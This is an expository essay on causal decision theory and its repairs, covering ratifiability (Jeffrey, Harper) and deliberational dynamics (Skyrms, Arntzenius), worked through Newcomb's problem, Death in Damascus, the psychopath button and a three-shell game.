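# Ratifiability and deliberational dynamics as repairs to causal decision theory

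## Causal decision theory and choices that undermine themselves

According to causal decision theory, a rational agent chooses the act she expects to cause the best results. Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard, William Harper, Brian Skyrms and David Lewis developed the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s. According to its main rival, evidential decision theory, she chooses the act she would be most pleased to learn she had done. The two theories agree on most decisions. They differ when an act is a sign of something good or bad that the act does nothing to bring about.

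Causal decision theory runs into trouble when settling on an act gives the agent evidence that another act would have been better, because the theory's recommendation then changes. Philosophers have proposed two linked repairs. One is a ratifiability test, which requires that a choice still look best on the supposition that the agent has made it. Richard Jeffrey introduced the test, and Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, gave it a causal form. The other repair, deliberational dynamics, treats deliberation as a process in which the agent revises her degrees of belief step by step until they settle. Skyrms developed it, and Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, used it to amend the causal theory.

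### Two ways of scoring an act

A credence is a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. A state is a way the world might be that, together with an act, determines the outcome. P(K) is the agent's credence in state K. The utility of doing act A in state K, written u(A and K), is a number for how much she values the result. P(K | A) is her credence in K conditional on A, the credence she would have in K if she learned that she does A.

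Both theories score an act by averaging the utilities of its possible outcomes. They use different weights. The evidential value of an act is

V(A) = the sum, over all states K, of P(K | A) × u(A and K).

Its causal utility is

U(A) = the sum, over all states K, of P(K) × u(A and K).

In 1978, Gibbard and Harper used V for an act's worth as news and U for its efficacy. The formula for U above is from Lewis in 1981, and it requires states that the act cannot influence.

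An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why the restriction matters. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he should not study. His mistake is to treat passing as a state, when studying affects whether he passes. Lewis's states avoid this mistake because they describe how the outcome depends on the act. Here, the states are that the student would pass either way, that he would pass only if he studied, and that he would fail either way. Suppose his credences in these are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, that passing is worth 10 to him, and that studying costs him 1. Then U(study) is 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 and U(not study) is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so he should study.

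### Newcomb's problem

The standard case for distinguishing V from U is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already guessed her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the predicted choice was that box alone. She knows all this, and thinks the predictor is 90% reliable whichever way she chooses.

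| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box alone | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Let a dollar be one unit of utility. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, and taking two is strong evidence that it is not, so

V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(two boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000.

On evidential decision theory, she should take one box, by a wide margin. Causal utility is calculated using her current credence, p, that the million is there. U(one box) is 1,000,000p, and U(two boxes) is 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000. Taking two boxes therefore has a causal utility 1,000 higher, whatever the value of p.

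Philosophers still dispute which answer is right. Those who favour one box point out that people who take one box generally leave richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the million is either there or not by the time of the choice, and that the set-up rewards people for being irrational. Both sides can agree that the causal advice stays the same whatever the agent's credences, which is what matters for decision instability. Taking two boxes dominates taking one, meaning it does better in every state. Since U weights the outcomes of both acts by the same credences, the dominant act always has the higher U.

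So learning from her own decision does not change which option the agent prefers. Suppose she starts with p at 0.5, where the scores are 501,000 for two boxes and 500,000 for one. She resolves to take both, treats the resolution as evidence about the prediction, and lowers p to 0.1. The scores fall to 101,000 and 100,000. She now thinks the opaque box is probably empty, but this gives her no reason to change her mind. If she leaned towards one box instead, p would rise to 0.9, and two boxes would still lead, by 901,000 to 900,000. Armendt (2019) observes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that deliberation in this problem can lead directly to near certainty that one will take both boxes and find the opaque one empty.

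### Death in Damascus

When no option dominates, the advice can shift. Gibbard and Harper gave the best-known example in 1978, adapting a tale that Somerset Maugham used in his play *Sheppey* and that, by Armendt's account, goes back at least to the ninth century. A man runs into Death in Damascus. Death seems startled and tells the man to expect him tomorrow. That night the man flees to Aleppo, where Death turns up the next day and explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

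The decision problem arises when the man understands how Death works. Death lists a city for each day in an appointment book, and the man dies if and only if he is in the city listed for that day. Death fills in the book weeks ahead from highly accurate predictions. The man cannot now change the entry, so the two possible entries are proper states for calculating causal utility. Harper sets the utilities at −100 for meeting Death and 0 for escaping.

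| | Book names Damascus | Book names Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | −100 | 0 |
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | −100 |

Neither act dominates, so the better choice depends on which entry the man thinks more likely, and his own plans are evidence about that. Suppose he begins with a credence of 0.6 that the book names Damascus. Then U(stay) is −60 and U(go) is −40, so he should go, and he decides to. But if Death's predictions are 90% reliable, his decision is evidence that the book names Aleppo, and his credence in that entry rises to 0.9. Now U(go) is −90 and U(stay) is −10, so he decides to stay. That decision is evidence that the book names Damascus, so U(stay) becomes −90 and U(go) becomes −10. With a predictor closer to perfect, as in Harper's version, the gap after each change of mind approaches 100.

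The problem does not depend on the symmetry of the case. Harper also considers adding 5 to both Damascus outcomes, because staying would let the man visit his mother. The bonus breaks the tie in evidential decision theory, where V(stay) rises to −85 and V(go) remains −90, so he should stay. But once he is sure of staying, U(stay) is −85 and U(go) is −10, so causal decision theory favors going.

Philosophers use the term "decision instability" for cases in which no available option looks best once the agent expects to take it. Instability requires that leaning towards any option gives the agent evidence that another is better. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice also provides evidence, but that evidence does not reverse the ranking of the options.

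### The psychopath button

A case in which one option is perfectly safe is harder to dismiss than Death in Damascus, where the man is in a terrible position and perhaps no theory could offer him much. *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005, a draft of an article published in 2007) describes a man named Paul who can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. Paul would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live among them than die. He is also quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

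Arntzenius puts numbers on the case and calls the man Johnny.

| | Johnny is a psychopath | Johnny is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Push | −100 | 10 |
| Do not push | 0 | 0 |

Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01. Conditional on his pushing it is 0.9, and conditional on his not pushing it is 0. Pushing does not make anyone a psychopath, so the states are again outside his influence. At the outset

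U(push) = 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9

and U(not push) is 0. By the causal theory's lights he should push.

Suppose he accepts this and becomes sure that he will push, though his finger has not yet moved. His credence that he is a psychopath goes up to 0.9, and the same sum now reads

U(push) = 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89,

where Arntzenius's paper has −80, a slip in the arithmetic that leaves the argument untouched. Not pushing still scores 0, so Johnny should leave the button alone. If he becomes sure that he will, his credence that he is a psychopath drops to 0, and U(push) climbs to 10. The button looks attractive again.

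If Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9 given that he pushes and 0 given that he doesn't, then his overall starting credence of 0.01 must equal 0.9 times his credence that he will push. His credence that he will push is therefore 1/90, or about 1.1%. So when pushing gets its favourable score of 8.9, Johnny is almost certain that he will not push.

### Egan's argument

Egan uses the case to refute the causal theory outright. The argument has three premises.

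1. The correct theory of rational decision does not endorse irrational acts.
2. Causal decision theory endorses pushing the button.
3. Pushing the button is irrational.

It follows that causal decision theory is not the correct theory. Causal decision theorists had themselves used this form of argument against evidential decision theory. In the smoking lesion case, Susan knows that smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because a certain condition tends to produce both. She prefers smoking to not smoking whether or not she gets cancer. Since smoking is evidence of cancer, evidential decision theory can advise her to abstain, and many philosophers, Egan among them, took that as a decisive objection to the theory.

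The second premise follows by arithmetic, provided that Johnny acts on his initial credences. Supporters of causal decision theory have focused on that condition, because the same formula gives −89 once he expects to push.

Egan relies on intuition for the third premise, inviting readers to set their theories aside and put themselves in Paul's place. In a less clear-cut companion case, Mary is wondering whether to shoot a rival. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10, and not shooting 0. She has practised and thinks she would probably hit. But most people who shoot have a brain lesion that also spoils their aim, so if she learned that she was shooting, she would expect to miss. Egan thinks it irrational for Mary to shoot, but concedes that some people do not share this intuition. One sound counterexample would be enough, though, and nearly everyone seems to find it irrational for Paul to press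 the button.

Both verdicts rest on the general principle that an agent with two options should not take the one she confidently expects to cause the worse outcome. Egan allows exceptions where a small chance of a very good result makes a gamble worthwhile, but Johnny's payoffs rule this out at a credence of 0.9. The principle is difficult to apply here because, before he decides, Johnny thinks there is only a 1% chance that pushing would kill him. He confidently expects it to kill him only on the supposition that he pushes, so a defender of causal decision theory can ask whether the principle covers such conditional expectations.

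Egan's diagnosis is more telling than the appeal to intuition. The idea behind the causal theory is that one should do what one expects to bring about the best results. The formula for U implements this idea by holding fixed the agent's present credences about what depends on what. This works well in Susan's case, because smoking gives her evidence about a disease that it does not cause. But pushing the button would give Johnny evidence about what pushing would do, and a formula that leaves out this evidence can favour an act that he would expect to be a disaster once he learned he was doing it. The same feature of the formula produces both results, so one cannot simply remove it. Evidential decision theory gives the verdict Egan wants about the button, since V(push) is −89 and V(not push) is 0, but it gives Susan the wrong advice. Egan admits that he has no third theory to replace the two.

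Arntzenius is not convinced by the intuition. Perhaps Johnny should ignore what pushing would indicate about him, as a causal decision theorist ignores such evidence in Newcomb's problem, and push. Arntzenius's objection rests instead on the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her own decision. "Regret" here means a change in how she ranks the options after deciding but before any outcome is known. An agent who takes both of Newcomb's boxes satisfies the maxim because she still ranks two boxes above one after deciding, but Johnny violates it whichever option he chooses. Joyce (2012) similarly describes the whole family of cases as ones in which choosing any act provides evidence about its effects that undermines the reason for choosing it.

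The complaint that causal decision theory gives the wrong advice is therefore separate from the complaint that its advice is unstable. Death in Damascus raises only the second, because neither city is obviously the correct choice. The button case raises both. Egan objects only to pushing, but the instability affects both options, since a Johnny who is certain that he will not push is also certain that he is not a psychopath, and so calculates that he is passing up 10 units of utility. A repair might stabilize his deliberation without advising him not to push. Evidential decision theory does advise him not to push, but it leaves that causal calculation unchanged.

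## Ratifiable choices: Jeffrey's test and Harper's causal version

Richard Jeffrey wanted a theory of choice that made no use of causal notions. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), he ranked acts by their evidential value. Skyrms recounts in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990) that Newcomb's problem and others like it later persuaded Jeffrey that the act with the highest evidential value is not always the one to choose. Jeffrey thought that a rational agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and in the second edition (1983) he added a test to the evidential theory to try to get that answer.

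Jeffrey's test is that an agent should make only ratifiable decisions. A decision to do A is ratifiable if no alternative has a higher evidential value than A, judged by the credences she would have once she had finally decided on A. Sobel quotes Jeffrey's motto for this in *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986): "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

### Deciding and performing

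The test relies on a gap between deciding to do something and doing it. Suppose an agent has decided to take one box. To find the evidential value of taking both given that decision, she has to suppose that she will take both anyway, which makes sense only if a decision can miscarry. In Jeffrey's examples, a stroke could prevent a prisoner from making the confession he had decided to make, and a secret dose of sodium pentothal could make him confess after he had decided to keep quiet. A change of mind does not count, because the agent is supposing that her decision is final.

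Let V(B | decide A) be the evidential value of performing B, given a final decision to do A. In Newcomb's problem, suppose that the prediction tracks the agent's decision with 90% reliability, and that slips between decision and performance have nothing to do with the prediction. Once she has decided on one box, her credence that the million is there is 0.9 whichever act she goes on to perform, so

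V(one box | decide one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000

V(two boxes | decide one box) = 0.9 × 1,001,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 901,000.

A decision to take one box is therefore not ratifiable. Given a decision to take both, her credence in the million is 0.1, so taking both has an expected value of 101,000, compared with 100,000 for taking one. The decision to take both is thus the only ratifiable one. The evidential theory originally favoured one box because it compared 900,000 with 101,000, which are calculated given different decisions. Under the test, she compares the two performances given the same decision.

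Joyce's encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* describes the amended theory as a two-stage procedure in which the agent discards the acts that fail the test and then maximizes expected utility among the rest. The argument about the boxes also assumes that the agent's decision "screens off" her performance, meaning that once she knows what she has decided, her performance gives her no further evidence about the prediction.

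### Where the evidential test fails

Bas van Fraassen described a case in which the decision does not screen off the performance. Two prisoners, one a clone of the other, must each confess or keep quiet. Each prisoner's utility is the negative of his years in prison.

| | Other confesses | Other keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | −4 | 0 |
| Keep quiet | −10 | −1 |

Confessing dominates, and Jeffrey thought it the right choice. But each prisoner treats his own choice as strong evidence of the other's, so keeping quiet has the higher evidential value, about −1 compared with about −4 for confessing. The ratifiability test favors confessing if the prisoners' slips between decision and act are independent. If a prisoner has decided to confess, confessing has a value of about −4 and keeping quiet about −10. If he has decided to keep quiet, confessing has a value of about 0 and keeping quiet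 about −1. Confessing is better in both cases, so it is the only ratifiable choice.

Van Fraassen supposed instead that whatever might stop one prisoner from confessing, after he had decided to, would probably affect his clone in the same way. Their performances then match even when they differ from their decisions. Given a decision to confess, keeping quiet scores about −1 and confessing about −4, so confessing is not ratifiable and keeping quiet is. Jeffrey's test has the same weakness in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor foresees which boxes the agent will actually take, including any slips, then even after the agent decides to take both, taking one has an evidential value of 900,000, compared with 101,000 for taking both.

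Sobel also rejects the test, but he finds this story far-fetched. Things like strokes and collisions with trucks are what stop people from carrying out a final decision, and there is little reason to expect them to happen to both prisoners or to neither. His own counterexample is about a man in a cinema who badly wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. The man is also nearly sure that the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen, too fast for him to notice, exactly when there is some left. And he is nearly sure that he will go for popcorn only if this signal influences him. Going is very good if there is popcorn and very bad if there is none. Staying in his seat is bad if there is popcorn and so-so if there is none.

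Since he is nearly sure that there is no popcorn, he should stay where he is. But if he decided to stay and then went to the lobby after all, his going would be a sign that the signal was working on him, and so that there was popcorn. Given a decision to stay, going therefore has the higher evidential value, so that decision is not ratifiable. A decision to go is ratifiable, because it is strong evidence of popcorn, and an accident on the way to the lobby would not weaken that evidence. On Jeffrey's test, he should therefore go, even though he is nearly sure that there is no popcorn.

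Jeffrey defended the test in 1981. By Sobel's account, he had given it up as a general solution by the time he finished the second edition, where he remarked that it works in many of the troublesome cases but not all. In *Subjective Probability* (2004), he again conceded that ratification does not always make the evidential theory agree with the causal one. His defence by then was that Newcomb problems are not genuine decisions, because people who know so much about how their acts correlate with the states cannot see their choices as causes of the outcomes. Joyce disagrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that an agent who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about her own acts to her prior evidence, since her decision gives her new evidence.

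Joyce argued in 2007 that the motivation for the test was causal from the start, so even if it gave the right verdicts, it would not produce a purely evidential theory. Newcomb's problem shows why this is plausible. A decision to take one box is much better news than a decision to take two. Someone who cared only about good news would have no reason to give up the first decision merely because, once she had made it, she would get another $1,000 if she slipped and took both boxes. The obvious reason to care about that extra money is causal, since taking the second box would add $1,000 to whatever is already in the first.

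### The causal definition

Causal decision theorists kept the idea of the test and changed the measure. Harper supposes that the agent does A, not merely that she decides to, and compares causal utilities on that supposition. An option A is ratifiable if

U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B,

where

U(B | A) = the sum, over all states K, of P(K | A) × u(B and K).

The agent treats A as evidence when she assigns probabilities to the states, then works out what B would cause with those states held fixed. Harper points out that players in game theory already reason this way. A player treats her own choice as evidence about her opponent's, then holds the opponent's choice fixed while she checks whether a different reply would have given her a higher payoff.

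This definition does not need a gap between deciding and performing. In Newcomb's problem it gives the same figures as before. Given that the agent takes one box, taking one scores 900,000 and taking both scores 901,000, so only taking both is ratifiable. In the clone case, only confessing is now ratifiable, whatever a slip might indicate. Given that a prisoner confesses, his clone probably confesses too, so confessing scores about −4 and keeping quiet about −10. Given that he keeps quiet, confessing scores about 0 and keeping quiet about −1.

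Skyrms argues that no other formal definition makes sense once a theorist has separated the acts from states that they cannot influence. Jeffrey and his allies agreed that an agent should choose an act with maximum causal utility, and they wanted the test to lead an agent who reasons with evidential values to such an act, so they could not accept a substantively different definition. Nor could they replace U with V throughout. An agent who is certain that she does A gives B probability zero, so her credences conditional on B are undefined, and so is B's evidential value. V can still be used for A's side of the comparison, because U(A | A) is the same sum as V(A).

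Skyrms also proves a result in the test's favour. If an agent's credences in the states, conditional on each act, change continuously as she deliberates, and the act A of which she finally becomes certain has remained ratifiable up to that moment, then A also has the highest causal utility at that moment. This is because once she is certain of A, supposing that she does A changes none of her credences, so U(B) equals U(B | A) for every B. However, the proof requires a list of states outside her influence, and anyone who has such a list can calculate U directly. Skyrms concludes that ratifiability is important mainly for reasons other than rescuing Jeffrey's system.

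### Harper's rule

Harper uses ratifiability as a filter within causal decision theory. The agent rules out every unratifiable option and, from the rest, chooses the one with the greatest unconditional causal utility, which is U calculated with her present credences. Harper accepts that the proposal is radical, since it can forbid the option with the highest U. He defends it by arguing that committing to an unratifiable option immediately gives the agent evidence that the commitment is irrational.

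The rule handles the popcorn case well. On the causal definition, going and staying are both ratifiable, because going indicates that there is popcorn and staying indicates that there is none. The choice between them then depends on unconditional utility, which is higher for staying, so the man stays in his seat, as Sobel thinks he should.

In the psychopath button case, whichever option Johnny expects to take, the other scores higher, so neither is ratifiable. Harper's theory therefore does not endorse pushing, and Egan's second premise is false of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly concludes that Egan's cases count against maximizing unconditional utility and not against causal theories that include ratification. But most people who reject pushing also think Johnny should leave the button alone, and Harper's theory does not tell him to. Harper has "no qualms" about this. He regards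 problems without a ratifiable option as pathological and accepts that the theory makes no recommendation in them.

### Tossing a coin in Damascus

Some of these problems have a ratifiable option if the agent can use a mixed strategy, which assigns a set probability to each of several acts and leaves the choice to chance. In Death in Damascus, neither pure option (a single act) is ratifiable, because settling on either city makes the other look better.

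Now let the man toss a fair coin to choose his city. Harper assumes that Death can predict that he will toss but not how the coin will land. If p is the man's credence that the book names Damascus, then

U(toss) = 0.5 × (−100p) + 0.5 × (−100(1 − p)) = −50,

whatever the value of p. To check whether tossing is ratifiable, he needs the value of p given that he tosses. If it is 0.5, then U(stay | toss) and U(go | toss) are also −50. No alternative does better, so tossing passes the test, though only by a tie. Standard game theory recommends the same mixture if one treats the problem as a contest in which Death wins whatever the man loses, since it guarantees −50 against any strategy that Death might adopt.

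The tie depends on that credence of 0.5. If tossing made the man 60% confident that the book named Damascus, going would be worth −40 and tossing would not be ratifiable. Tossing can also fail to be ratifiable if a visit to his mother adds 5 to both Damascus outcomes. Harper still recommends the fair coin, now worth −47.5, but at a credence of 0.5 staying is worth −45. Tossing is ratifiable only if the man's credence that the book names Damascus, given that he tosses, is 0.525, where all three options are worth −47.5. Whether a mixture is ratifiable therefore depends on what choosing it indicates about the prediction, and the description of the case often doesn't specify this.

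Mixing can also improve the expected outcome. Reed Richter, who thought that instability showed the superiority of the evidential theory, imagined two partners who each choose A or B and expect each other to choose alike. If both choose A, they get 10 each. If they choose differently, they get 100 each, and if both choose B, they lose 1,000 each. Richter advised choosing A. This choice is unratifiable, because anyone who expects her partner to choose A would do better with B. Harper instead recommends choosing A with probability 0.9244. If the partner uses the same mixture and the two chance devices are independent, each can expect 16.8, more than the 10 each would get if both chose A.

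### The three shells

Skyrms devised a game in which one pure option is ratifiable but very poor. An agent chooses one of three shells and keeps whatever is under it. A very good predictor has already placed the money according to the shell he expected her to choose. Harper treats him as certain to be right about pure choices. The amounts are in dollars, each again worth one unit of utility.

| | Shell 1 predicted | Shell 2 predicted | Shell 3 predicted |
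|---|---|---|---|
| Take shell 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Take shell 2 | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| Take shell 3 | 0 | 100 | 20 |

If she takes shell 1, it holds ten cents and the others hold nothing, so shell 1 is ratifiable. If she takes shell 2, she gets $10 but would have got $100 from shell 3. If she takes shell 3, she gets $20 but would have got $200 from shell 2. Shell 1 is therefore the only ratifiable pure option. But Harper calculates that at least one of the other shells has a higher unconditional utility unless she is more than 99.86% sure that the predictor foresaw shell 1. If she gives each prediction a credence of one third, shell 1 is worth about 3 cents, shell 2 $70 and shell 3 $40.

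A mixed strategy removes the embarrassment. Suppose she takes shell 2 with a chance of 2/3 and shell 3 with a chance of 1/3, and that, given this mixture, her credences in the corresponding predictions are also 2/3 and 1/3. Then

U(shell 2 | mixture) = 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 200 = 73.33

U(shell 3 | mixture) = 2/3 × 100 + 1/3 × 20 = 73.33,

and shell 1 is worth nothing. The mixture is worth $73.33 and is ratifiable. At her starting credences of one third its unconditional utility is $60, far above that of shell 1, so Harper's rule selects it. Shell 2 scores higher still at $70, but it fails the test, and an agent who took it for certain would find $10.

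Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, gives the ratifiable mixture as an even chance of shells 2 and 3. His answer differs from Harper's because the two take the mixture to indicate different things. Harper matches the agent's credences to the chances in her mixture, while Weirich looks for an equilibrium with a predictor who cares only about being right. In Weirich's equilibrium, the predictions still have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, so his mixture is also worth $73.33.

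### When the agent cannot randomize

Skyrms warns against assuming that a ratifiable mixture exists. The drawbacks of randomizing might outweigh its benefits. The predictor might foresee that the agent will randomize, or even foresee the result. If Death could predict the result of the toss with 90% reliability, tossing would be worth −90. But given that the man was going to toss, his credence in each entry would be 0.5, so staying in Damascus would be worth −50 and tossing would not be ratifiable.

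Weirich's objection concerns agents who cannot randomize because their world is deterministic, or who would be heavily penalized for randomizing. In Death in Damascus, Harper's rule then gives no advice, although Weirich thinks there is a rational choice when one city is somewhat better than the other. In the shell game, the rule gives advice that is worse than none. Shell 1 is the only ratifiable option left, so the agent must settle for ten cents, when she would have received $10 from shell 2 or $20 from shell 3. Weirich thinks she should take shell 3.

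Harper cannot dismiss this case as pathological in his sense, because it has a ratifiable option. A defender might reply that someone predicted to take shell 1 could get at most ten cents, just as someone predicted to take both boxes could get at most $1,000. The comparison is weak, because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the agent believes about the prediction, whereas shell 1 is best only if she is already almost certain that the predictor expected her to take it. Committing to shell 2 gives her a reason to prefer shell 3, and vice versa, but neither commitment gives her a reason to prefer shell 1.

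Rabinowicz (1985) questioned Jeffrey's principle in a Swedish article. In other work from the same period, he defended unconditional causal utility with an example that Harper considers similar to the shell game. Skyrms describes a case of this kind, a two-player game without mixed strategies in which each player's only ratifiable option is never better than either of her other options and is sometimes worse. When no option is ratifiable, Rabinowicz recommends the act that currently has the highest U. Skyrms agrees that an agent who sees that she is in such a problem may as well take that act, even though she can foresee regretting it.

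Harper replies that his rule can justify commitment to weak equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no player gains by switching, though she might do equally well. He counts this in his favour because game theory already recognizes these equilibria as solutions. This defence is reasonable for games in which each player expects the other to play her part in the equilibrium. It is much weaker for someone choosing among the shells, who may begin by thinking it quite likely that the money is under the other two.

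Weirich proposes a rule that does not depend on mixtures. An option A drops out if some option B is better on the supposition of A and no chain of switches leads from B back to A, where each switch must be at least as good as staying put. The agent then chooses the remaining option with the highest evidential value. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box drops out because taking both is better and no chain leads back. Shells 2 and 3 lead back to each other, so both remain along with shell 1, and the agent chooses shell 3, which has the highest evidential value at $20. Under the same rule, Johnny should not push the button, since pushing and not pushing also lead back to each other and not pushing has the higher evidential value. The drawback is that evidential value decides all such circular cases. An agent who follows the rule and takes shell 3 believes, as she takes it, that $200 is under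 shell 2. Weirich acknowledges that Ellery Eells had the opposite intuition about a similar game.

Harper also suggests that a man without a coin might randomize through his own deliberation. If leaning towards either city always makes the other look better, he may remain equally likely to choose either, and if he then had to act, he would in effect be carrying out the mixed strategy. Whether this helps depends on how he revises his credences as he deliberates, and on whether they settle.

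## Deliberation as a process that settles: Skyrms and Arntzenius

Whether a man without a coin could randomize by deliberating depends on how far leaning towards a city changes his beliefs, and where the changes stop. Skyrms proposed a model of these changes in 1982, using a "mean demon" problem that, as Armendt notes, has the same form as Death in Damascus. He developed the model in a 1990 book, *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*.

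### One round of deliberation

The agent starts with an act credence for each act, which is her degree of belief that she will perform it. She then deliberates in rounds (Pacuit 2012, in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*).

1. She calculates the causal utility of each act from her present credences in the states.
2. She averages these utilities, weighting each by its act credence. The result is the status quo, the value of her present state of indecision.
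3. She adjusts her act credences by a rule that seeks the good. Such a rule raises the credence of an act only if the act is better than the status quo, and it raises the total credence in the acts that are better.
4. She revises her credences in the states to fit. The simplest method holds fixed her credences in the states conditional on each act, so that her new P(K) is the sum, over all acts A, of her new P(A) × P(K | A).

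She then starts again with the new credences. A set of credences that this procedure leaves unchanged is a deliberational equilibrium.

She knows that her calculation is itself evidence, so she does not immediately perform the act that scores highest in the first round. If she thinks further rounds might change her decision, and she loses nothing by deliberating longer, she has a reason to continue.

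Harper reports one of Skyrms's rules. Let c(A) be the amount by which U(A) exceeds the status quo, or 0 if it does not exceed it. Then

new P(A) = (k × P(A) + c(A)) / (k + the sum of c over all acts).

The number k measures caution. The larger it is, the less the agent's credences move in each round.

If the agent revises her credences in the states in the same way under each rule, all rules that seek the good have the same equilibria. These are the credences at which no act is better than the status quo. The value of the status quo is the average of the acts' utilities, weighted by her credences in them, so at equilibrium every act to which she gives any credence ties for the highest causal utility. Certainty of doing A is an equilibrium exactly when A is ratifiable, since supposing what she is already certain of changes nothing. The model also has equilibria in which she remains undecided.

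### The button again

In the psychopath button case, let x be Johnny's credence that he will push. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9x, so

U(push) = 0.9x × (−100) + (1 − 0.9x) × 10 = 10 − 99x,

and U(not push) is always 0. He starts with x at 1/90, where U(push) is 8.9. The status quo is 1/90 of that, or about 0.1, so c(push) is about 8.8 and c(not push) is 0. With k at 100, his new credence in pushing is (1.11 + 8.8) / 108.8, or about 0.091. Further rounds give these figures.

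| Round | P(push) | P(psychopath) | U(push) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.011 | 0.010 | 8.90 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.099 | 0.089 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.1006 | 0.0906 | 0.04 |
| Limit | 10/99 | 1/11 | 0 |

If Johnny is less cautious, with k at 10, he overshoots. His credence in pushing jumps to 0.474, where pushing is worth about −37. His credence then falls to 0.172, then to 0.154, and gradually approaches 10/99, or about 0.101. Either way, he ends up about 10% confident that he will push, and he calculates that the two acts are equally good.

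Arntzenius gives the equilibrium credences as 10/110 for pushing and 9/110 for being a psychopath. This is a slip, because at those credences U(push) is still 1 and Johnny should keep raising his credence in pushing. The correct equilibrium credence that he is a psychopath is 10/110.

### An uneven choice of cities

When visiting his mother adds 5 to both of the man's Damascus outcomes, staying and going have equal expected utility if p, his credence that the book names Damascus, is 0.525. If he is practically certain that Death predicts correctly, p matches his credence that he will stay, so in equilibrium he is 52.5% confident of staying. If he takes Death to be 90% reliable, p is 0.1 plus 0.8 times his credence that he will stay, and the equilibrium credence rises to about 0.531.

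Harper gives the equilibrium as 1/2, but at that credence staying is worth 5 more than going, so any rule that seeks the good moves the man towards staying. In game theory, 1/2 is instead the chance of staying that gives him the best guaranteed expected utility. If he stays with chance q, his expected utility is −95q if the book names Damascus and 105q − 100 if it names Aleppo. These are equal at q = 1/2, which guarantees him −47.5 whatever Death has written.

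The guarantee makes the man's prospects the same whichever entry Death has made, while equilibrium makes his two acts equally good given his beliefs about the entry. The two calculations agree in the original Death in Damascus and in Richter's problem of the two partners, because their payoff tables stay the same when acts and states are swapped. Adding a bonus for staying removes that symmetry.

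Harper also assumes that the man will reach the equilibrium, which the rule does not ensure when k is small. Suppose that, in the original problem without the bonus, Death is practically certain to be right and the man begins 60% confident of staying. With k at 100, his credence that he will stay goes to 0.54 and then approaches 0.5. A rasher deliberator, with k at 10, has the same equilibrium but never reaches it. His credence goes to 0.27, 0.83, 0.13 and 0.88, and eventually alternates between about 0.89 and 0.11 for as long as he deliberates.

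In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz likes the general picture but asks why a rational agent who discovers that an act has a higher expected utility should become very slightly more confident that she will do it. If she knows that she maximizes utility, she has some reason to become more confident, but that knowledge doesn't determine by how much. The rule above can also raise a credence from 0, which ordinary updating on evidence cannot do. Skyrms has another rule, which multiplies each act credence by the ratio of the act's utility to the status quo. Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, reports that Skyrms considers this rule closer to Bayesian updating because it leaves credences of 0 and 1 unchanged. For the same reason, though, it could never lower Johnny's credence that he will push if he began certain of it.

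### The argument from regret

Arntzenius describes his theory as little more than an exposition of Skyrms's work. He adds an argument, based on his maxim against foreseeable regret, that rationality requires equilibrium.

He makes part of this maxim precise in a principle he calls Weak Desire Reflection. How desirable an agent now finds an option should equal how desirable she expects, on average, to find it later, provided that she only learns something in between. He supports the principle by imagining a friend who shares your values and initial credences and has learned more than you, but may only advise you. You should follow the friend's advice, and your better-informed future self is in the same position.

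Evidential decision theory violates this principle in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent types her choice into a computer and sees what is in the boxes before anyone acts on it, but doesn't fully trust her memory of what she typed, so she still gives each act some credence. With the sums used earlier, taking one box has an evidential value of 900,000 before she looks, and taking both has 101,000. These values become 0 and 1,000 if she sees an empty box, and 1,000,000 and 1,001,000 if she sees the million. So she prefers one box before she looks, although she is certain that she will prefer two afterward, whatever she sees.

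This can happen because V uses credences in the states conditional on acts, and the average of those credences over everything she might learn can differ from their present values. U uses unconditional credences, whose average equals their present values if she expects to update rationally. A causal decision theorist in Newcomb's problem therefore prefers taking two boxes by 1,000 both before and after looking.

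Ordinary causal decision theory violates the maxim in the button case, but it does not violate Weak Desire Reflection there. Johnny starts with a credence of 1/90 that he will push. If he learns that he will, pushing is worth −89, and if he learns that he will not, it is worth 10. The average is

1/90 × (−89) + 89/90 × 10 = 8.9,

which is exactly its present causal utility. The argument about the friend therefore gives less support here than it does in Newcomb's problem. A friend who knew what Johnny was going to do would advise the opposite, but Johnny does not know which advice he would hear, and on average it favours pushing. To condemn the causal theory in this case, Arntzenius needs the broader maxim that no decision should be one the agent will regret on making it. Joyce and Armendt reject his conclusion about what equilibrium requires.

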